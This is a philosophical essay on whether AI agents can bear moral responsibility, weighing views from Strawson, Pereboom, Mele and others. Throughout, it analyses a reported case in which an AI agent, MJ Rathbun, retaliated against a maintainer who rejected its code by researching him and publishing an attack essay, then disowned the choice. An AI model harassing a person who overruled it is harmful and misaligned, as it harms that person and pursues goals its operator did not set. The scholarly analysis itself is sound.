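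This view does not tell us which list of capacities is right. Checking the lists against ordinary adults, whom Semler treats as the one uncontroversial example of moral agents, does not settle it either. Ordinary adults can respond to reasons, make choices and keep commitments, but they also have bodies, feelings and childhoods, so a list that includes feelings and a list that omits them will both count a typical adult as responsible. The two lists give different answers for a machine that responds to reasons and feels nothing, which is the kind of case we wanted a list to decide. Considering unusual people helps only a little, since philosophers also disagree about whether to blame psychopaths.

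Defenders of the view can accept this, because they claim only that we can choose the criteria by moral argument and that whether a system meets them is then a matter of fact. They can also insist on consistency. If we excuse people only because they lack certain capacities, we need a reason to exempt a machine that has them, and "it is a machine" is not a reason. This is a problem for people who are sure that AI systems cannot be responsible but have never said why. A critic can answer it by naming a further condition, such as consciousness or the right kind of history, and arguing that it matters in people as well.

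A separate problem is that Fischer and Ravizza do not say exactly how regular an agent's recognition of reasons must be, and Fleig-Goldstein does not say how much pressure a commitment must survive. Defenders can reasonably reply that borderline cases do not make clear cases unclear. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes responsible, but a two-year-old is not and a healthy forty-year-old is. Fleig-Goldstein says that there is no determinate fact about the exact age at which someone becomes competent to vote or drive, and that societies have to set practical thresholds. He allows that a toaster that went and found bread when it ran out could have a weak commitment to making toast, but he does not think this would make it a responsible agent. List similarly accepts that free will may come in degrees.

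The reply works best when the relevant capacities develop together, as they roughly do in children. A fifteen-year-old usually understands reasons and controls himself better than a five-year-old, so one rough threshold can serve for both capacities. MJ Rathbun could search years of a stranger's work and build a case from it, which few teenagers could do, yet it abandoned its own rule about decency after a single refusal, so it isn't halfway between a child and an adult. To decide whether it is a borderline case, we would first have to decide how much each capacity counts, which we have seldom had to do for children.

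## The view that the way AI systems are made rules responsibility out

Some critics hold that we already know enough about how people build AI systems to be sure that none of them can be responsible, whatever the tests find. They therefore see no need to work out how much each of MJ Rathbun's capacities counts. One of their arguments is that nothing in a language model's architecture could amount to a commitment. Another is that a machine cannot be responsible if somebody designed it to have its capacities, even if it has every capacity of a human adult.

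### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the argument from architecture in explicit steps:

Premise 1: Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bind itself by commitments.

Premise 2: Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to attribute its actions to itself.

Premise 3: Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.

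Premise 4: Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attribution.

Conclusion: These systems are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. When a woman sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about something only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. He thinks commitments need the intrinsic kind, because someone who makes a promise has to understand what she has promised to do and be able to recognise later whether she did it.

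The first premise is normative. Keshet supports it by comparing a liar, whose deception expresses a commitment to a course of action, with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out negligence. A man who forgets to lock the gate of a swimming pool has not committed himself to leaving it open, but people may still blame him if a child drowns. Keshet could answer that the man broke a commitment he already had, so the premise can probably be kept in some form. The second and third premises concern what commitment and free will consist in, which no experiment could show. The fourth is the factual premise, and Keshet defends it largely by describing how language models work.

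The probability that a model gives each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) comes from a score, by a formula called the softmax. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are in play, one that begins an insult and one that begins an apology, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the insult has a probability of about 73%. At a temperature of 0.5 it has about 88%. A random draw then settles which of them appears, and nothing in the model decides the matter.

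Keshet is right that this draw is not a choice, and Kant would have agreed, but the draw is only the last step. Engineers can remove the randomness, and presumably Keshet would not think this changed how responsible the model is. If anything in the system resembles weighing reasons, it happens while the model computes the scores, and we can't learn anything about that computation from the fact that the draw is not a choice.

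Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. In his description, the model learns by predicting each next token of human-written text, always given the correct earlier tokens. This accurately describes the first stage of training, but developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model samples its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Much of the ability of current reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, comes from this stage. Keshet discusses reasoning models mainly as ordinary models with something added, such as a prompt to work step by step or a vote among several answers.

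These systems learn more than the regularities of human language, and an argument that claims to follow from known facts about how they are made should not say otherwise. Correcting this error doesn't show that the systems mean anything by what they write, since the standard of success still comes from outside them, as it does for a dog that a trainer rewards with biscuits.

### Agents with memory and tools

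The rest of the fourth premise applies better to a chatbot that answers one question and stops than to an agent. Keshet relies on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem: if a system defines its symbols only by other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them could have a meaning of its own. MJ Rathbun was not quite in that position, because when it wrote that Shambaugh had closed its request, its words were causally connected to a request he had in fact closed.

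Keshet would say this is not enough. He notes that even models trained on images and sound tend to rely on text and to describe things that are not there. That is good evidence that their grounding is poor, but an odd reason to think they have none, since on his own account a thermometer cannot be mistaken. A model that reports a dog in an empty yard, looks at the picture again and withdraws the report behaves more like the woman than the thermometer.

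He also holds that each output comes from a computation without self-reference, so the system can neither endorse nor disown what it has done. MJ Rathbun's list of lessons and its apology look like attempts to do both, although it soon denied having had any choice. Keshet gives the example of a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defends breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. MJ Rathbun's record looks rather like this. But an agent that can read its own earlier statements could notice the conflict and act on it. Researchers can find out whether a particular agent does so over a long task, but not from the transformer design alone.

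Keshet can reply that none of this record-keeping means anything to the system, but this changes the meaning of the fourth premise. If self-attribution is the ability to keep track of one's actions, answer for them and revise one's plans, some agents have part of it. If it requires that the actions matter to the agent from its own point of view, neither a log of the agent's behaviour nor a diagram of its architecture will show it. Keshet mostly says that there is no evidence of comprehension or of a first-person perspective in these systems. That would justify declining to blame them for now, but the premise is the stronger claim that they lack both.

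He makes the stronger claim harder to defend by allowing that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis in people. A complete description of neurons firing would not mention meaning either. So the fact that we can describe a model entirely in terms of probabilities cannot show that meaning is absent, unless Keshet can say what brains have that computers lack. For this he turns to John Searle, who imagined a man in a room using a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Many people find the example convincing, and many do not. It was published in 1980, and nothing that engineers have since learned about transformers makes it much stronger or weaker. (If meaning requires experience, the dispute is really about consciousness, and about whether a "moral zombie" that acts well or badly without feeling anything could deserve blame.)

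Two of Keshet's replies to objections go wrong in a similar way. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes in turn. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not prove that a system's states mean anything to it, but functionalists are also talking about the causes inside the system. He tells compatibilists that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour, but behaviour can depend on both. A doctor who learned to recognise a dangerous rash from thousands of cases can still respond to a good reason, such as a patient mentioning an allergy. Statistical learning explains how the model came to behave as it does, but whether it responds to reasons depends on what it does when the reasons change.

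### Landmines, worms and Johnson's triad

Twenty years earlier, before anyone had built a transformer, Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argued that computers can never be moral agents, but that it is also a mistake to treat them as morally neutral. She took from the philosophy of action a standard list of conditions for an action that we can judge morally:

An agent has internal mental states, one of which is an intending to act.

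The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.

The internal states cause this behaviour and direct it rationally.

The behaviour has an effect.

The effect falls on a moral patient.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these except the first. She says they would have no intendings to act even if we stretched "mental" to cover their internal states. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, who is about to do something terrible, and each has a gun within reach. Only John forms an intending to act and shoots her. Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom. She admits that such freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks morality makes sense only if people have it.

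This is a normative premise that compatibilists reject, and it leaves her with a factual premise she can't establish. She considers the reply that neural networks may also be non-deterministic, and answers that we can't know whether this would resemble human freedom in the way that matters. That seems right, but it supports leaving the question open, whereas she concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. The same standard would also leave Jack unable to know whether John is free.

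The better part of Johnson's argument is that artifacts depend on people. When a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies, no designer or soldier intended to kill that child. Yet the mine did not kill by itself, as a falling rock might, because people made it to explode under pressure and put it where it was. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns better methods over time. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but they programmed it to learn that way, and their ignorance means only that they took a risk. In her view, designer, artifact and user form a triad that acts together, and the artifact is a moral entity, a component of human action that makes a moral difference.

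The facts Johnson relies on are true of MJ Rathbun, as they are of every AI agent so far. Companies trained its models, programmers wrote OpenClaw, and an operator set it running and left it alone. The triad is therefore a good reason not to excuse the operator, but a weaker reason to exempt the agent. A hired killer acts together with the client who pays him and the people who trained him to shoot, and the client's guilt does not remove his own. To exclude the machine from blame, Johnson also needs her claim about freedom.

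### Borrowed goals

A related argument holds that an AI agent's goals always derive from human goals. Developers choose what to train a model for, and an operator gives it a task. If it then sets goals of its own, it does so to carry out the task. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin wrote of artifacts in general that without an agent there is no purpose, and so no function. The argument's normative premise is that a being is not to blame for pursuing goals that all come from someone else.

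The factual premise is less clear when an AI system works on long tasks. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun wanted it to contribute to scientific software, and getting a particular change merged served that aim. Discrediting the man who refused the change probably didn't, since it was likely to alienate people in open-source projects. The attack still rested on a human goal in the sense that the agent would not have been on the site without one, but apparently nobody wanted the attack itself. The longer an agent works without instructions, the more chance there is that it will pursue goals that began with a person but no longer serve one.

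If "rest on" means only that human goals came earlier in the chain of causes, the premise is true of MJ Rathbun, but also of many people. Suppose a couple have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and raise him to love farming. His goals rest on theirs in this sense, but if he poisons a neighbour's well to get more land, their ambitions don't excuse him. A defender of the argument will say that the son could have come to reject farming, or at least to adopt it as his own goal, and that a machine cannot. That reply needs a theory of what makes a goal someone's own, and of whether a designed goal can ever become the machine's own.

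### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered character

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) observe that critics usually pick a capacity, call it necessary for responsibility, and point out that robots lack it. Engineers then promise to add it to the next generation. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and revise them in light of reasons. They argue that the robot still might not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities.

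Proponents of this view model their argument on a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys it. Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up loving her work, and she endorses her new values if she reflects on them, as Ann would. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every psychological respect that seems relevant, the difference must lie in their histories.

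Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's account of compelled values to robots. In Mele's sense, a value or desire is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it, cannot do anything that would make it possible to get rid of it, and did not arrange this herself. An agent does not authentically possess a compelled value. Mele added that a being could have compelled values from the start, if a devil created it with them. A robot seems to be in this position. It needs an objective before it will do or learn anything, even if it later learns a great deal that its makers never foresaw. The objective might be to maximise a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. Somebody else installed the objective and the robot cannot get rid of it, so whatever the robot does because of it is not fully its own.

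The factual part needs some adjustment for language models. Developers use a reward function to train a model, but the finished model does not necessarily try to maximise it. The model keeps a set of dispositions in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. MJ Rathbun could edit its soul file but not the weights of the companies' models it ran on, so it could drop some of its aims but probably not others. Hakli and Mäkelä's description is roughly right on this point.

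But people cannot shed everything either. Nobody chooses to want food or fear pain, and few parents could stop caring about their children. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the objection that genes and upbringing also shape people. They reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether people are influenced. A soldier's son, for example, may absorb his father's values, become a mercenary, grow sick of killing and end up as a peace activist. This example illustrates well how people make values their own, but it describes a capacity, and Hakli and Mäkelä have already granted their robot every capacity. A robot that could do what the son did could shed at least many of its engineered values. They also say that compulsion does not have to come from an agent. If so, evolution, which gave people their fear of pain, seems to compel them as much as an engineer compels a robot.

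Hakli and Mäkelä offer their argument as an explanation of why people feel so firmly that robots are not responsible, not as a proof. They defend it again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which also considers whether a person and a robot might together form a responsible group, an idea close to Johnson's triad. In both works, they need a difference between an engineer's influence and a parent's that does not depend on what the resulting agent can do. Philosophers had been looking for such a difference for some time, in response to two stories meant to show that none exists.

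### Pereboom's four cases

Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, writes that compatibilists had struggled with Derk Pereboom's argument for over a decade. In each of his cases, Professor Plum kills a person called White for his own advantage. Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility. He acts in character and on no irresistible desire. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would have acted differently if he had had certain strong reasons to, and he can generally understand moral reasons and act on them. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

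Case 1: Neuroscientists created Plum and control his brain by remote signals, producing the reasoning that leads him to kill White as it happens.

In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since. In his present circumstances, this programming makes it inevitable that he will decide to kill.

Case 3: Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.

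In Case 4, Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his selfish reasoning.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. For instance, it can't matter whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the murder. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and that if the world is deterministic, this is true of everybody. He means responsibility in the sense that involves basic desert, and he does not deny that society may have to restrain Plum.

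### Mele's zygote argument

Mele's story removes even the programming. Diana is a being who knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. She has worked out that it will grow into a man who will think the matter over rationally, judge that he ought to do a certain thing, and do it, thereby bringing about the event. The man is Ernie. He has excellent self-control, and nobody interferes with him after conception. The argument runs:

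Premise 1: Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible.

The second premise is that, for freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.

Conclusion: In a deterministic universe, nobody is free or morally responsible.

Greene and Cohen make much the same point with Mr Puppet, whose genes and childhood a group of scientists arranged. These arguments would also exempt ordinary adults, whom Hakli and Mäkelä want to keep holding responsible while exempting a designed robot. They therefore have to agree with Pereboom about Case 2, disagree with him about Case 4, and find a relevant difference somewhere between the two.

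### Hard-line and soft-line replies

Michael McKenna named the two ways a compatibilist can answer such stories. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. A soft-line reply agrees that he is not responsible, and identifies a defect in him that ordinary people do not have.

Harry Frankfurt held that if a person identifies with the motives he acts on, it is irrelevant how he came to have them, and he saw no paradox in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. Gary Watson likewise could not see why being determined by somebody's plan should leave a person with less control than being determined by nature. On this view, Beth is responsible too. If the brainwashers had given her a murderer's values and she had killed someone the next morning, Frankfurt would have to blame her, though he could also blame the brainwashers. Many philosophers find this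 hard to accept, but those who accept it have no reason to exempt a machine merely because somebody designed it.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff defends a soft-line reply to cases of direct control. He argues that when another agent's interference is part of the process that produces an action, that process is not an exercise of the victim's agency. Plum in Case 1 is then more like a glove puppet than a murderer, which lets compatibilists reject the first step of Pereboom's argument. Buckareff's view would also clear MJ Rathbun of responsibility if the operator had secretly dictated the essay. It gives Hakli and Mäkelä little support, because an AI agent that runs for days without instructions resembles Plum in Case 2.

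Fischer also draws the line between Case 1 and Case 2, but he bases it on the ownership condition in his theory. In Case 1 the neuroscientists bypass Plum's own way of reasoning, so he is not responsible. In Case 2 they gave him his way of reasoning, and it is as much his own as anyone's is. Fischer therefore blames Plum in Case 2, and he also blames Ernie. Mele thinks compatibilists in general should find Ernie responsible, because Diana had no earlier values of his to override. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who took their theory from Mele. They can still point to Mele's remark about the devil, but Fischer and Mele, who have done the most to make history matter to responsibility, mostly hold that being designed does not rule responsibility out.

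### Who is the source of the action

The doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* looks for a soft-line reply that does cover design. It begins with a proposal by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the causal source of an action as the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When a woman goes home, the source is normally her decision, because in a wide range of circumstances she would have gone if she had decided to and stayed if she had not. In Ernie's case, the source is Diana. Hannah Tierney and David Glick objected that a pothole might be the causal source of a crash, yet nobody would excuse the distracted driver who hit it. The thesis therefore proposes a narrower condition, that someone is not responsible for an action if another agent's action was its causal source.

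This explains why ordinary people are usually responsible. Their parents are the source of some of their habits and tastes, but not of most of what they do. Parents also do not select their child's genes, which depend on chance and evolution. A person indoctrinated by a cult from birth might be exempt from responsibility. The thesis concludes that all existing AI systems are exempt too, because their designers are the source of most of their actions. It also concludes that designers could in principle create a responsible agent if they let something like evolution shape it.

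The conclusion about existing systems is less secure than the rule it rests on. Diana aimed at one event and could be certain of getting it, whereas the companies that trained MJ Rathbun's models had presumably never heard of Shambaugh. *Artificial Moral Agency* argues that designers with a different purpose would have built a system that acted differently. That shows the designers' choices were a cause of the attack, but not that they were more strongly connected to it than anything in the agent was. Someone trying to predict the attack would probably have learned more from the agent's state after the rejection than from the developers' plans. Researchers could test this by varying the training and the agent's state separately to see which affects its behavior more.

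They could not investigate the rule in the same way. Mele imagined that Beth might get Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field, with no dean or brainwashers involved. Under the thesis's rule, Beth is responsible for what she does next if nobody arranged the field, but not if somebody did. Mele thinks she lacks autonomy in both cases. Her brain and values would be the same the next morning either way, and studying the field would not show whether the thesis or Mele is right.

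### What a complete training record would leave open

The positions differ as follows, assuming a deterministic world and an AI system that meets every condition for responsibility other than those about its history. Some entries apply a view to a case its holder did not discuss.

| Position | Is Beth responsible? | Is Ernie? | Is an ordinary adult? | Is the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | No | No | No | No |
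| Frankfurt and Watson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fischer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Artificial Moral Agency* | No | No | Yes | Only if no designer is the source of its actions |

Everyone in this table agrees about what happened to Beth and Ernie, because the stories stipulate it. Suppose a developer published a complete record of how a model was made, including every document it learned from, every score it received, every instruction to the people who rated its answers, and every change to its weights. For Frankfurt, the record would matter only if it revealed something about what the model is like now. Hakli and Mäkelä would take it as detailed confirmation that other people had installed the model's values. Pereboom would see the model as another agent determined by earlier causes, as he would the developer.

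The record would matter most to Fischer, since he distinguishes between giving an agent its way of reasoning and bypassing one it already has. The first stage of training looks like the former. Overwriting the character of an agent that has worked for years under stable values looks more like what the dean did to Beth. Much of what developers do falls in between. After the first stage, a model can write in the voice of almost anyone, and further training makes one helpful character dominant. Someone could call this an upbringing, because there was no settled character to replace, or a brainwashing, because it suppressed many others. A record of exactly which numbers changed and when would fit both descriptions.

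## The view that responsibility is a standing people grant

People resent one another without knowing how the other person's character formed. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, thought philosophers arguing about free will had lost sight of such feelings. Those he called optimists believed that blame and punishment would still make sense in a deterministic world, because they regulate behaviour. Pessimists answered that a wrongdoer must deserve blame, and that nobody could deserve it unless determinism were false. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that usefulness is not enough, but he found the missing element in how people feel about the way others treat them, rather than in a special kind of freedom.

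### Resentment and the objective attitude

Strawson's reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, are responses to the good or ill will people show in their actions. If a man treads on a woman's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help her or acting out of contempt, but she will resent it far more if he acted out of contempt. These attitudes rest on a demand that others show a reasonable degree of goodwill. When someone else is injured, the counterpart of resentment is moral indignation, and a person who fails to meet the demand herself may feel guilt. On this account, to see someone as morally responsible is to see them as a member of the moral community who is subject to that demand.

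An excuse such as "he didn't realise" shows only that someone did not flout the demand, which still applies to him, whereas "he's only a child" suspends the demand. People then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see the other person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Someone who takes it can fight or negotiate with the other person, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

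Most people take the objective attitude toward software. When the operator told MJ Rathbun to act more professionally, he or she was presumably adjusting a tool rather than expressing hurt feelings. The commenters who took the agent's side against Shambaugh seem to have felt something closer to indignation on its behalf.

### Why determinism would not end the practice

Strawson mainly argues that no general theory about causes could oblige people to take the objective attitude to everyone. Determinism does not give every wrongdoer an excuse, since it does not imply that nobody ever knew what they were doing. It cannot show that everyone is exempt either, because people exempt those they regard as abnormal or immature, and not everyone can be abnormal. People who became convinced of determinism might still give up resentment. Strawson found this practically inconceivable, because ordinary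 relationships leave people open to such feelings and people are too deeply committed to those relationships. He added that when people do take the objective attitude to someone, they do it for reasons such as the person's being deluded, and never just because the person's behaviour has causes.

A critic can object that the question is what people ought to do, not what they are able to do. Strawson replied that people have no choice about whether to have these attitudes in general, so it is pointless to ask whether the choice would be rational. He added that if they did have the choice, they could make it rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life, and whether determinism is true would have no bearing on it.

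According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some readers take this argument as the psychological claim that people are incapable of giving up the attitudes altogether. Others take it as the conceptual point that nobody can support or challenge a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes. The psychological claim is a poor defence, since people might be incapable of giving up something wrong. The conceptual point is more promising, and it fits Strawson's comparison with induction, the habit of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. People can refine their standards for induction, but they did not choose the habit and could not give it up. Likewise, they can criticise particular acts of blame by standards within the practice.

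Strawson was defending a practice among human beings. Like Kant's argument, his does not exempt MJ Rathbun merely because a computation produced the attack, but it also gives no reason to include machines in the practice. People apparently can choose whether to include them, a choice Strawson thought they lacked about one another, since engineers adjust language models all day without feeling that they have abandoned a relationship. If his second answer applies to machines too, people should decide by considering how including them would affect human life.

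A difficulty with granting standing for its benefits is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "Strawson's Point," the claim that the social benefits of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason to blame them. Resentment responds to ill will, and good effects do not make it fitting. Not everyone thinks Strawson was this strict. Still, anyone who wants to grant machines standing for the benefits should explain whether people would resent the machines or only behave as if they did.

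Strawson also described how a being can enter the practice gradually. Parents cannot take either attitude purely toward a small child, because the child is not yet capable of full moral relationships but is becoming so. Their praise and punishment are partly rehearsals, which gradually become genuine. It may be hard to bring up an AI system in the same way, because a child who is told she should be sorry learns over several years what being sorry is, whereas MJ Rathbun had a text file of lessons that a later session might read, perhaps running on a different company's model.

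### Wallace on fair blame

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, Wallace (1994) developed Strawson's idea into a criterion. He argued that holding someone responsible means being susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt in dealing with that person, and that an agent is responsible insofar as it is fair to hold the agent responsible. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Feeling Good*, he starts with the stance of the person who judges, not the agent who is judged, and then uses principles of fairness to determine when that stance is appropriate.

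Wallace's appeal to fairness helps with a common complaint about Strawson, that a whole community's feelings can go wrong. Small children do not become responsible because a village blames them exactly as it blames adults. Wallace can say that the village treats them unfairly, even if nobody there has noticed.

Fairness is harder to apply to machines. Blaming a printer for a paper jam is not unfair to the printer, which has no interests, but the printer is still not responsible for the jam. If an AI system has no interests either, nobody can wrong it by blaming it, and the criterion seems to count it as responsible too easily. Wallace could answer that holding someone responsible involves making a demand, and that a demand makes no sense when its target cannot understand it. Blaming the system might also be unfair to other people, such as a victim who receives an apology from a program while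 its operator stays anonymous.

### How far to include machines

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe made the most direct proposal of this kind about AI in a 2020 paper, suggesting that philosophers stop arguing about what machines are and ask how far people should include them in practices that normally assume moral agency. Matplotlib's maintainers had already answered part of this question. Their rule that a human must understand any new code presumably ensures that someone can answer for the code later. They did not need a theory of machine minds to adopt this rule. Another project might let agents submit code but not review it, or restore an agent's access after a month of good conduct.

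An advantage of this view is that people can settle such questions by discussing what they want from the practice. But a project could apply the same rules to an unreliable script that nobody would blame. Deciding to give a machine a role therefore does not settle whether to regard it as responsible for what it does in that role.

Mark Coeckelbergh suggested that appearances might be enough for responsibility. People cannot inspect one another's minds, and in ordinary life they treat others as responsible based on how they look and act. Perhaps they could treat artificial agents the same way. But a company can adjust how a model appears. A friend's contrition is reasonable evidence that she understands what she did, partly because nobody trained her to sound contrite. In later work, which Lima and colleagues cite, Coeckelbergh concentrated on the people whom AI systems affect and the answers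 that the humans involved owe them. That concern is easier to defend, and it does not require giving the machine any standing.

In 2021, Daniel Tigard asked which ways of holding people responsible we could also direct at machines. The question is useful because responsibility comes in several kinds. People can judge that an output reflects badly on a system, ask the system for its reasons, and correct or restrict it. They have done all of this with MJ Rathbun. It is much less clear that they can hold a system accountable as they would an adult, by making it face what it did and expecting that to trouble it.

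### Chatbots that promise

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the way people talk to chatbots already commits them to treating chatbots as responsible. Asserting, promising and ordering are speech acts, things a person does by saying something. If a man promises to mow your lawn and forgets, you can complain in a way that a passer-by cannot, because he owed it to you in particular. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after it is sold. Its owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and he comes home to cold food. It sounds natural to say that Alexa let him down. Löhr thinks Amazon did not let him down, because the device was working as advertised and the manual warned that it would make mistakes while learning.

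Most philosophers who have written about chatbots' speech acts treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for a person or company. Philip Nickel, for example, calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions, such as ordering chocolate, but denies that it covers everything a learning chatbot says. The MJ Rathbun case fits his view. The operator claims not to have read the essay before it appeared, so it would be strange to say that the operator asserted through the agent that Shambaugh was insecure.

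Löhr concludes that we must either broaden the notion of responsibility so that chatbots can have some, or accept that chatbots do not really speak, which leaves us with no words for what they do. He prefers to broaden the notion.

The other option is not as bad as Löhr makes it sound. People say that a clock says six without supposing that it has made a commitment. One view Löhr mentions treats chatbot speech as make-believe, and readers can easily describe a promise that a character breaks in a novel. Companies may also have to answer for more than he allows. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described in a law firm's article on Mondaq, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. That chatbot was closer to the chocolate order than to a companion that has adapted to its owner for a year, so the case does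 not refute Löhr. But if broadened responsibility means only that the owner may correct Alexa and expect better next time, it is a convenient way of talking that has little to do with deserving blame.

### Who keeps the score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, starts from similar ideas about language and concludes that responsibility stays with people. He borrows from Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe commits herself to that claim. If she cannot defend it when someone challenges her, the others stop taking her word for it. Fenoglio argues that only the human keeps score in a conversation with a language model. People decide whether the output is correct and how much it counts for, and they answer for it.

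Fenoglio therefore holds that standing is something people confer, not a capacity that a system could have or lack. The criterion for having it is "not behavioral but positional". Someone who holds the position is open to challenge and sanction, and bears the consequences when others withdraw their trust. Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could show that a system meets this criterion, not even research in which models report on their own internal states. More capable models would make mistakes about standing more serious, but they would be no closer to having it.

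Some kinds of standing certainly exist only because people grant them. No test of a woman's eyesight or knowledge of the rules can show that she is the referee, because the league has to appoint her. But a sensible league appoints people who can see the pitch, and the players could legitimately complain if it appointed someone who could not.

Parts of Fenoglio's criterion also seem to fit MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh publicly challenged its claims, some commenters took its grievance seriously, and anyone with control over its accounts could have closed them as a sanction. It is doubtful whether the agent bore consequences in the sense of having something to lose, but that depends partly on what the system is like and not only on its social position. Fenoglio leaves open whether AI systems could meet the criterion under future institutions. If they could, his claim that responsibility cannot pass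 to machines is true only while people assign responsibility as they do now.

### What people do when asked to blame a machine

If people grant standing by how they respond, surveys of their responses are relevant. Lima and colleagues based their bail cases on the records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment program called COMPAS had scored. In one experiment the AI system or human advised on bail, and in the other it made the decision. The researchers asked about eight kinds of responsibility, for example whether the agent had the authority to prevent further offences and whether it should compensate those harmed by a new one.

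Participants treated AI systems and humans about the same for causation, liability and blame, and expected both to justify their decisions. The liability result is odd, since a bail program has no money to pay anyone. Some participants may have meant that the victims deserved compensation, without thinking much about where it would come from.

Earlier experiments suggest that how much people blame a robot depends on the details of the story. As Lima and colleagues report, Bertram Malle and others found that people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to take the action that would have done the most good overall. Furlough and colleagues found similar levels of blame for robots and humans when the story described the robot as autonomous and as the main cause of the harm. Lima and colleagues also cite research according to which people look for an intentional agent to blame and, if they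 can't find one, begin to see intentions in other things. This could explain some of the anger at MJ Rathbun, whose operator nobody could name.

None of this shows that the machines are to blame. A survey in 1650 showing that most villagers blamed witches for a failed harvest would have been good evidence of what the villagers believed. But they were wrong even by their own standards, because they thought people deserved punishment for harm they had done, and the witches had done none. Participants in a bail experiment may be wrong in the same way. If they would withdraw their blame after learning that the program understood nothing about defendants or their rights, their answers rest on a belief about the program that could be false. Lima and colleagues mention holding AI systems responsible alongside humans as an approach that would agree with public opinion. That agreement is a reason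 to expect the policy to be popular, and possibly a reason for a democracy to consider it, but it is not a reason to think that the program deserves blame.

The surveys are also limited as evidence of the practice, because agreeing that someone should blame a program is different from resenting it. Resentment is one of a set of attitudes that includes gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. To show that AI systems are acquiring the standing Strawson described, researchers would need to find people consistently forgiving them, feeling betrayed by them and caring whether they were sorry, over a long period. People may well respond this way to companion chatbots before they do to bail software.

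### Exemptions and the return of evidence

The main objection to treating responsibility as a standing is that people exempt infants because infants cannot understand what they are doing, not by decree. Strawson's examples of exemption are people who live in a world of fantasy, people whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, and people with no moral sense at all. A family can be mistaken about any of these. If relatives dismiss a woman's complaints as delusions and later find out that her neighbour was poisoning her dog, they have made a factual error and owe her an apology.

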